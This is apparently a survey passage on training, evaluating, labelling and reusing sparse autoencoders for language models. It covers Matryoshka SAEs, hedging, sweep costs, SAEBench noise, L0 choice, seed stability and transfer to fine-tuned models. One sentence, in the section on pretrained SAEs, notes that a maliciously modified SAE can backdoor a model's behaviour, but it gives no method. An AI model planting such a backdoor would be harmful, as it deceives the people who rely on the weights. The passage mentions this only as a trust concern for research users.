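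A Matryoshka SAE makes this shortcut costly by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The user picks a series of increasing widths, m₁ < m₂ < … < M, and the loss adds up the error at each:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α · (auxiliary loss)

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. With widths of 2 and 5 and the earlier BatchTopK result, f = (2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0), the inner reconstruction uses the first two latents and the outer one also uses the third.

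Suppose the inner level contains the latent for female names but not the one for Lily. If the general latent stays off on "Lily", the inner level's reconstruction lacks both g and s, and its squared error is 2. If the general latent fires, only s is missing and the error is 1. Training therefore favours keeping the general latent active on "Lily", and the Lily latent can specialise in s.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, using five levels that started at 2,048 latents. They measured absorption on the first letters of words by counting how often the latents for a letter failed to fire and a latent for a specific word fired instead. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE also split each letter across three latents on average, compared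 with one for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance, 70% compared with 72%.

Training took about 50% longer with five levels. The increase is modest because the SAE encodes each activation only once. The software then adds each level's contribution to a running reconstruction and measures the error after each addition. This approach can still save time overall if a researcher wants both general and specific latents, since the usual alternative is to train several SAEs of different widths.

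### Hedging in narrow levels

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are very narrow SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs mix correlated concepts together when they have too few latents for all the concepts in their input.

The Lily example shows why. Suppose an inner level has one latent, which fires with strength 1 on every female name, and 20% of those names are Lily. If the latent points along g, the direction for female names in general, its error is 1 on "Lily" and 0 on the other names, which averages 0.20. If it points along g + 0.2s, where s is the direction specific to Lily, the error is 0.64 on "Lily" and 0.04 on the others, which averages 0.16. The mixed direction has a lower loss but no longer represents female names cleanly. When Chanin's team trained a single-latent SAE on artificial data with these proportions, the latent contained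 about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one.

This is called hedging. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixture causes no extra latents to fire. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and narrowing it does the reverse.

One experiment measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it for another 250 million tokens, and checking how far the old latents had moved along the new directions. A control run trained the original SAE for equally long without new latents, to rule out changes that would have happened anyway. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as SAEs got wider but was still present at 65,536. A separate test added a single latent, which came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for the HTML attribute "rel",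 which web pages mainly use to link stylesheets.

SAELens therefore warns against very narrow inner levels. Its example uses levels of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, but the smallest is still in the range where hedging was strong.

Chanin and colleagues partly fixed the problem by giving the inner levels less weight. Absorption removes some of the specific concept from the general latent's encoder weights, while hedging adds some, so with the right balance the two can roughly cancel. They trained SAEs with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, all with k = 40, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. Giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which leaves the smallest with 0.32, beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers couldn't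 explain why a similar test gave a different result. They also show that a single weight per level can't always balance every concept.

Users of this design must choose the number of levels, their widths and perhaps their weights, in addition to k. Changing k later may mean interpreting the latents again. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

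The matching pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. According to SAELens, they can easily be 10 to 100 times slower to train and run than a traditional SAE.

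## Sweeps, evaluation and labelling

After choosing an architecture, the user has to set the learning rate, width, L0 and number of training tokens, and the best value of one often depends on the others. For example, wider SAEs need more tokens and tend to work best at a higher L0. Settings that work at one site may fail at another. Researchers therefore run a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in chosen settings, and then choose the best of the resulting SAEs.

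### The arithmetic of a sweep

Suppose a researcher compares every combination of six L0 values, three widths (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents) and two learning rates at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This takes 36 runs, each using 500 million tokens. Producing an activation takes about 2.0 billion operations, and training on it takes another 0.11, 0.45 or 1.81 billion, depending on the width. The figures in the table are based on an A100 running at 40% of its nominal speed and rented for $2 an hour.

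| | Each run regenerates activations | All runs share one cache |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, billion operations per token | 72 | 2 |
| Training the 36 SAEs, billion operations per token | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Total time | 112 hours | 34 hours |
| Rental | $224 | $68 |

The cache would take up 2.3 TB in 16-bit precision and cost about $1.80 a day to keep in cloud storage. It saves $156 of computing, enough to pay for nearly three months of storage. A researcher who knows all 36 settings in advance can do almost as well without a cache. The SAEs need about 76 GB of memory in total, before temporary results, so they could train in three groups, each on a fresh stream of activations, in about 38 hours altogether.

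### Carrying settings from one site to another

Repeating this sweep at all 78 sites of Gemma 2 2B would mean 2,808 runs and about 2,500 hours on an A100, even with shared activations. Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of this work by dividing the activations at each site by a constant:

x′ = x / c, where c = √(average of ‖x‖²)

The scaled activations have an average squared length of one. Without scaling, if activations at a later layer were ten times as long, the same relative error would make the squared error 100 times as large. The number of active latents would stay the same, so a given sparsity coefficient λ would have a hundredth of the influence it had at the earlier layer. Scaling also helps the learning rate carry over between layers. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient, so biases that must match longer activations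 would take longer to reach the right size.

Multiplying the trained SAE's biases and JumpReLU thresholds by c, while leaving its two weight matrices unchanged, makes it work on the original activations, so its users don't need to scale anything.

With this scaling, Lieberum's team could use the same learning rate and JumpReLU bandwidth for every SAE in the release and only had to vary λ. In the example above, reusing a known learning rate would halve the sweep to 18 runs and about 18 hours. However, scaling doesn't determine which L0 or width to choose.

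### What SAEBench measured

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs to compare seven training methods, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six L0 targets from 20 to 640. They used one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

The seven methods were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka BatchTopK, Gated SAEs and p-annealing. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. P-annealing gradually makes the sparsity penalty more like a count of active latents.

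The team scored the SAEs on eight measures. The times below are for 16k-wide SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using an RTX 3090. The setup work can be reused for many SAEs.

| Measure | What it tests | Minutes per SAE | Setup minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Sparsity, reconstruction and loss recovered | 9 | 0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts where it activates | 9 | 0 |
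| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept | 3 | 15 |
| Absorption | Whether latents for first letters stay off where more specific latents fire | 26 | 33 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about a city or person but not others | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not other subjects | 10 | 33 |
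| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute | 6 | 22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one category harms only that category's classifier | 2 | 5 |

The full set of evaluations takes 110 minutes per SAE, plus about two and a half hours of one-time setup. Evaluating one SAE therefore costs about 37 cents at the rental price in Adam Karvonen's estimate, compared with 20 cents to train it. Evaluating all 36 SAEs in the sweep would take about 69 hours, including setup.

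### Why no single score picks the winner

Better reconstruction at a given L0 didn't reliably lead to better results on the practical measures. Among the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven. But in the usual L0 range, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and close to best on sparse probing.

Reconstruction can be a misleading measure because an SAE can improve it without learning meaningful latents. Karvonen's team point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each activation its own latent. *SynthSAEBench* found that, on artificial data, its matching pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting the small overlaps between concepts' directions, without learning the concepts themselves.

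The practical measures also conflict. Wider SAEs had better descriptions and reconstruction, but for most methods they did worse on absorption and SCR. A higher L0 improved RAVEL and reduced absorption, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they don't combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

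Results on small models don't always carry over to larger ones. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly. Training on fewer tokens seems a safer way to save compute, since many scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that additional data helps less and less, but cautions that SAEs that behave similarly may have learned different latents.

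A flaw in training can also make an SAE look better than it is. In the first version of the benchmark, ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to a better training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any method. They believe absorption had looked low because many latents in the earlier SAEs were dead.

### How much of a score is noise

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench evaluations five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by at least

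2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For sparse probing with one latent, that is 0.035. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five brings it down to 0.004. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

SCR and TPP have a worse problem, since both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. An untrained SAE would therefore look better than a trained one, and Chanin recommends against using either metric. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which led on both. It doesn't weaken their RAVEL results, because the overall RAVEL score was among the more reliable ones. The audit didn't cover absorption.

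Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A benchmark can therefore help someone choose between very different SAEs, but in a sweep over two learning rates, the better score may be due to the seed.

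### What happens when L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes concepts together. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction.

Suppose concept A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with an unrelated direction, B, on another 40%, always at strength one. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. If they point along A and B, the SAE misses one concept whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the latent for A instead points halfway between A and B, it reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when A occurs alone. The average falls to 0.2, so training favours the mixed latent. This is a form of hedging, caused here by too few active latents rather than too few latents overall.

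Concepts that rarely occur together also mix, but with the opposite sign. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter. This mixture makes no sense as a concept, and steering a model with the latent could cause strange effects.

The researchers tested this on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would have meant rejecting the correct one. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them.

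Nobody knows the correct L0 for real language models, so the researchers used sparse probing as a guide. They trained 32,768-wide BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Probing scores peaked at an L0 of about 200 on both, although many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. This doesn't directly contradict SAEBench's suggestion of 50 to 150, which also takes other measures into account. The evidence covers only a few layers, because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute even for this study.

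They also propose a test that needs no labelled data:

c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs of latents

Here d_i is the direction of latent i. Mixed latents share components, so their directions overlap more and c_dec rises. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, but on Gemma it stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0. It is therefore better for ruling out an L0 that is much too low than for finding the best one, and using it still requires comparing several SAEs.

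Someone who can't run a full sweep should probably choose an L0 that is too high rather than too low. Training three 16k-wide BatchTopK SAEs together on 500 million tokens, with L0 values of 50, 100 and 200, would take under four hours on an A100. A single run can start with a high L0 and lower it during training. On the artificial data, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 still produced the correct latents, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not. An L0 that is too high also harms JumpReLU less than BatchTopK. Narrower SAEs need a lower L0, so a value from a much wider SAE may be too high. Someone who downloads a pretrained SAE can compare several L0 values only if the suite includes them.

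### How much the random seed matters

Even with every setting fixed, two runs can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

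By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

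Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the other SAE had no similar latent. If an SAE lacks a latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so comparing those SAEs with each other can't reveal differences caused by the seed.

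Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate of agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that an average latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The rate is higher partly because they compared only decoder directions, but they also used a different model and different SAEs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

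Removing unstable latents did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, although four times as many unstable latents were removed to make up for their lower activation rate. The unstable latents also lay in a similar region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have found the same structure and divided it up differently.

A researcher who wants to base a claim on a particular latent should therefore check it with another seed. This is practical for a single SAE, but running the 36-run example sweep with three seeds would raise the time from 34 to about 98 hours, even with a shared cache.

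### Dashboards and written labels

The latents in the chosen SAE still need interpreting. Researchers usually start with a dashboard, which shows how often each latent fires and the passages where it activates most strongly. For a 16k-wide SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, processing 10 million tokens would take about three minutes on an A100. At an L0 of 100, that produces a billion nonzero activations, or about 8 GB at eight bytes each.

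Finding enough examples of rare latents is harder. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through 131k-wide SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of latents never fired and 30% fired at most 200 times. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. A dashboard built from text unlike an SAE's training data can therefore make working latents look dead.

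The team had a language model write each label from 40 short passages, and estimated the cost at $200 per million latents with Llama 3.1 70B. This looks low, because the passages alone would cost about $440 at the token price they use elsewhere in the paper. EleutherAI had earlier estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million latents, or about $870 per million, compared with about $200,000 for all 1.5 million using older methods.

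Checking the labels takes more compute than writing them. In detection scoring, a language model reads a label and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token. Embedding scoring takes much less compute because a small model only measures how similar the label is to each passage.

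The table gives prices for a 16,384-wide SAE. The figures for labels written in one pass come from *Semantic Regexes* (2025), and the scoring figures come from Paulo's team, who used 100 passages per latent. The figures for refined labels come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), whose system repeatedly tests and rewrites each label.

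| Task | Language model | Price per latent | Price for 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, one pass | GPT-4o-mini | $0.00017–0.00021 | about $3 |
| Label, one pass | GPT-4o | $0.0028–0.0035 | $46–58 |
| Label, refined | GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $98 |
| Label, refined | Larger models | under $0.13 | under $2,130 |
| Embedding score | Small embedding model | $0.0005 | $8 |
| Detection score | Llama 70B | $0.0059 | $96 |
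| Fuzzing score | Llama 70B | $0.0068 | $111 |
| Detection score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.055 | $900 |
| Simulation, token by token | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 | $35,900 |

Fuzzing is good value, and its scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embeddings.

The case for refined labels is weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label ranked above the one-pass label for 64% of latents with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the system had up to four refined labels to choose from. With four refined labels and a one-pass label of equal quality, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

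Labelling every latent makes sense only after choosing an SAE. The 36 SAEs in the example sweep have just over a million latents in total. One-pass labels from GPT-4o-mini would cost about $200, but scoring them by detection would cost about $6,000, far more than the $68 of compute used to train the SAEs. SAEBench keeps this cost down by sampling 1,000 latents per SAE.

Labels, including the ready-made ones on Neuronpedia, can also fail on text unlike the examples used to write them. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The study selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that had labels about meaning and fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on a reworded English one. They also failed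 on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin. Selecting latents by their response to English probably exaggerates the gap between languages, but not the gap between alphabets. The labels didn't indicate either gap, so anyone using a latent to monitor text in another language has to test it on that language.

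## What a pretrained SAE saves and what it fixes in advance

Downloading a pretrained SAE avoids the training run, the hyperparameter sweep and often the feature labelling. But the user has to accept its creators' choices of model, layer, size and training text, and check that they suit the task.

### What loading costs

An SAE of width M with inputs of size d takes up about 8dM bytes in 32-bit precision, or four bytes per parameter. A 16k-wide SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B is therefore about 300 MB, and one with a million latents is about 19 GB. On a 100-megabit connection, the smaller one downloads in about 24 seconds and the larger one in about 26 minutes. Training the smaller one on as many tokens as Lieberum and colleagues used would take 22 hours on an A100 and cost about $44 at $2 an hour. Training the larger one on the same number of tokens would take 46 days and cost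 about $2,200.

Using an SAE takes about a quarter of the memory needed to train it, because the software doesn't store gradients or optimiser state. Gemma 2 2B takes about 5.2 GB in 16-bit precision, so the model and a 16k-wide SAE fit on an 8 GB graphics card. The million-latent SAE is nearly four times the size of the language model, though storing it in 16 bits would halve its size.

Setup can take longer than the download because even official instructions contain mistakes. On the download page for the 4B chat version of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues give an example that loads an SAE for layer 12. But they say its folder covers only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The model has 34 layers, so layer 12 is at about 35% and the example probably fails. The page also gives the wrong model name for the same folder. The example expects three return values, while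 version 6 of SAELens returns only the SAE. Old code like this should still run, but with a warning.

Some mismatches produce no error message. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The team scaled the activations to an average length of 64 before training, then adjusted the finished weights to work on unscaled activations. A user who reads about the scaling and applies it again will get the wrong latent strengths. The team also excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a document from training, so a user should exclude them from any test.

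The quickest check is to run some ordinary text through the model and compare the SAE's L0 and explained variance with the published figures. The formulas for explained variance also have to match, because He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, whereas the usual formula divides it by the variation around the mean activation. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an SAE that explains 70% of the variance by the usual formula would score 85% by theirs.

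The user also has to trust whoever supplied the weights, because a maliciously modified SAE can change a language model's behaviour, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Sweeps, metrics and labels

A good suite of pretrained SAEs includes the results of a sweep. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has widths of 16k and 262k at every layer, and up to a million latents at four layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262k width and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people. A user who disagrees can download several SAEs and compare them. By comparison, the 36-run example sweep would cost $68 for a single site.

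Suites usually come with quality measurements as well. He et al. tested all of their SAEs on 50 million tokens of held-out text, and McDougall et al. store each SAE's exact L0 in its settings file.

Neuronpedia's labels can save more money than the pretrained weights do. A user can search them for latents that may represent a concept, then read the passages where those latents activate. Labelling a 262k-wide SAE in one pass would cost about $50 with GPT-4o-mini or $730 to $920 with GPT-4o, and scoring the labels by fuzzing would add about $1,800. The labels have limits, however. He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a sample of latents from the 20 passages that activated each most strongly. About 10% showed no recognisable pattern, and the team notes that the method may miss how a latent behaves when it activates weakly.

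A public SAE also lets researchers refer to the same latents. According to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* guide, each SAE has an identifier made up of its model, layer, description and author. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is Joseph Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. With the latent's number added, anyone can look up the exact latent a paper describes. A latent in a privately trained SAE may have no counterpart in other SAEs, since two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share fewer than half of their latents.

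### Analysis still takes compute

Research with a free, pretrained SAE still takes compute and engineering time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used 26 downloaded SAEs, one for the MLP output of each layer of Gemma 2 2B, to study whether the model chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it, or picks each word as it comes.

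The researchers first found the latents that affected the next token and kept those whose directions also promoted some later token. They then suppressed these latents and regenerated the text. They counted the result as planning if the later token disappeared and both the next token and the words between the two changed. Testing each of the 16,384 latents individually at every layer and position of a 100-token text would take about 43 million trials, so they suppressed latents in groups of about 50.

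The study still took 250 GPU-hours on A40s, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Finding the relevant latents took about 10 hours, and the suppression tests took the other 240. Training the 26 SAEs on four billion tokens each would have taken about 140 hours on an A100. An A100 is about twice as fast as an A40, so downloading the SAEs saved roughly half the compute the project would otherwise have needed.

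### What the user can no longer choose

Whoever trained the SAE has already chosen the model, layer, site, width, L0 and training text. *Llama Scope* covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at three sites and includes transcoders, but it offers only two widths, about 32,000 and 131,000, and one L0, 50. A user who needs a higher L0, perhaps because a low one has mixed concepts together, can't get it from this suite. The random seed and any flaws in training are fixed too. In one test of Bloom's SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B, 48% of the latents never activated on 256,000 tokens of the text used to train it. Some of these probably activate only rarely, but the user has to store and run them all.

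The training text affects which subjects an SAE covers and how long a passage it can handle. He et al. cut their training documents to 1,024 tokens, then tested the SAEs on documents of 8,192. On the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. That is a fairly small loss for passages eight times as long.

Users don't always know what these choices were. Nainani and colleagues describe their Gemma Scope SAEs as TopK SAEs for 2,048-dimensional activations, but Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but it could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the study.

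### Using a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned model

Many public SAEs were trained on base models, but most people use the chat models made from them. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral 7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then ran both on the chat model. The base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. It also used more latents, with an L0 of 126 instead of 101, and explained 61% of the variance instead of 69%.

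Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Gemma 2. The base SAEs raised the chat models' loss almost as little as SAEs trained on those models did, but they left relatively more variance unexplained. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing concepts. It may also add some chat-specific concepts that barely affect next-token prediction, which a base SAE would miss without raising the loss much.

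Other researchers have also tested SAEs trained on base models on fine-tuned versions of those models. He et al. applied their SAEs to Llama's chat version, using real conversations. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested Gemma Scope SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested SAEs on models fine-tuned for mathematics and Python. The table shows how much each base SAE raised the loss of the original and fine-tuned models.

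| Fine-tuned model | Tested by | Loss increase, original | Loss increase, fine-tuned | Explained variance, original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat | Kissane and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.10 | 68% → 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | He and colleagues | 0.162 | 0.090 | |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | Farrell and colleagues | 0.863 | 0.886 | |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | Kutsyk and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.16 | 68% → 58% |
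| First-generation Gemma 2B, Python | Kutsyk and colleagues | 0.51 | 4.21 | 97% → −1,027% |

In four of the five cases, the SAE damaged the fine-tuned model about as much as the original, or less. But the damage was not always small, since an increase of 0.86 is large for either version of Gemma 2 2B. The improvement on Llama's chat model probably comes from the test text, since He and colleagues think chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors.

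The SAE fails completely in the last row, where the negative explained variance means that guessing the average activation every time would have been more accurate. The share of dead latents fell from 48% to 0.1% because the activations had moved into regions the SAE never saw in training, so the drop isn't an improvement. Kissane and colleagues had already found that SAEs don't transfer between this model's base and chat versions, whose weights differ unusually widely. The Python model had then gone through another round of fine-tuning.

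A user can check for this problem before loading an SAE by running the same text through both language models and comparing their activations. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the two Mistral models and 0.67 for the two Gemma models. Two pairs are too few to set a similarity cut-off, but the comparison takes only minutes.

Even when an SAE transfers well overall, it can fail on particular tokens. Less than 1% of activations are unusually large, mostly at start-of-text tokens and line breaks. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct these very badly when applied to a model they weren't trained on, and had to exclude them from most of their tests. Kutsyk and colleagues also had to exclude them when measuring loss and explained variance.

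Reusing an SAE also works poorly at the last layer. On Llama, residual stream SAEs transferred well at every layer except the final one. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly left to right. SAEs from the base version worked on the instruction-tuned one at all but the deepest of the six layers tested. Activations there feed almost directly into the model's predictions, which may be why fine-tuning changes them more.

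None of these measurements shows whether the SAE has latents for what the chat model learned, such as refusing harmful requests. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which SAEs trained on chat data had latents for refusal and SAEs trained on pretraining text did not. A researcher who studies refusal should therefore use an SAE trained on conversations, even if a base SAE raises the loss only slightly.

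### Compressed models

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compares Gemma Scope SAEs with new ones trained on a compressed version of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers compressed the model by removing the half of the weights in its attention and MLP layers that had the least effect on each layer's output.

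At layer 12, the new SAEs explained more variance than the original ones at all three sites: 88% versus 87% for the residual stream, 86% versus 80% for attention outputs, and 75% versus 63% for MLP outputs. But the original residual stream SAE raised the model's loss by less, 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the new one. It had less absorption by one measure but more by another.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Gupte and colleagues trained their new SAEs on the Pile, a public collection of text, because they believed Gemma Scope had used it, but Gemma Scope's training text is proprietary, according to He and colleagues. Some of the differences may come from the text or from how long each SAE trained. For the residual stream, at least, there is little reason to retrain before testing the original SAE. Gupte and colleagues didn't test quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision.

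### Specialised text

A general SAE uses most of its latents for concepts common on the web. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers totaling roughly 50 million tokens. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance on medical text than Gemma Scope's.

The latents differed too. Examples from the medical SAEs include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear, while Gemma Scope examples on the same kind of text include the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". These examples were selected, so they don't show how common each kind is. The medical SAEs also did better on automated scoring.

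About 94% of the examples came from one collection of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams. Part of the advantage may therefore be specific to exam questions, and the SAEs might do less well on hospital notes or research papers.

Training such an SAE takes little compute. Training a 16k-wide SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on 49 million tokens would take about an hour on an A100 and cost about $2. Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs were trained on about 80 times as many tokens but explained less of the variance on this text.

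### Fine-tuning or extending a downloaded SAE

Users can also download an SAE and train it further. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral base SAE on another five million tokens of chat-model activations. The result reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, handled the unusually large activations and had a lower L0. Estimated from operation counts, the extra training takes about nine minutes on an A100, while training from scratch takes a day. They didn't tune any settings for the extra training, but they didn't check whether the latents were as interpretable. Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs in a similar way.

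The same approach works for rare concepts if the user can find suitable text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers. They gathered 13.9 million tokens of similar passages from a large web collection and used them to fine-tune Bloom's SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B. The resulting SAE's latents promoted many more of the rare words in physics papers than did those of the same SAE fine-tuned on general web text. The experiments took under 12 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

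Matching passages by meaning worked better than matching keywords, especially when the SAE was tested on physics questions written in a different format. Training repeatedly on the small starting sample improved the SAE's results on similar papers but worsened its results on the physics questions, so it had partly learned the papers' format.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also make an SAE forget general concepts. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the downloaded SAE unchanged and training a small second one to reconstruct its error:

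e = x − x̂

x ≈ x̂ + ê

Here x̂ is the original SAE's reconstruction and ê is the second SAE's estimate of what the original missed. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token in training. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents are active. The table compares this method with others on United Nations debates, using an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Method | Explained variance, general text | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, general text | L0, UN debates |
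|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.695 | 50 | 56 |
| Fine-tune the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 | 81 | 50 |
| Add 1,024 latents and train only those | 0.716 | 0.774 | 52 | 64 |
| Train a second SAE on the error | 0.719 | 0.774 | 50 | 61 |

Fine-tuning the whole SAE gives by far the best result on the UN debates, so it is the right choice if the SAE will process nothing else. For mixed use, the second SAE is better, though adding latents works nearly as well. The gains were largest on Russian text, where explained variance rose from 0.455 to 0.725. Three of these small SAEs, for chemistry, Russian and UN debates, worked together with little loss.

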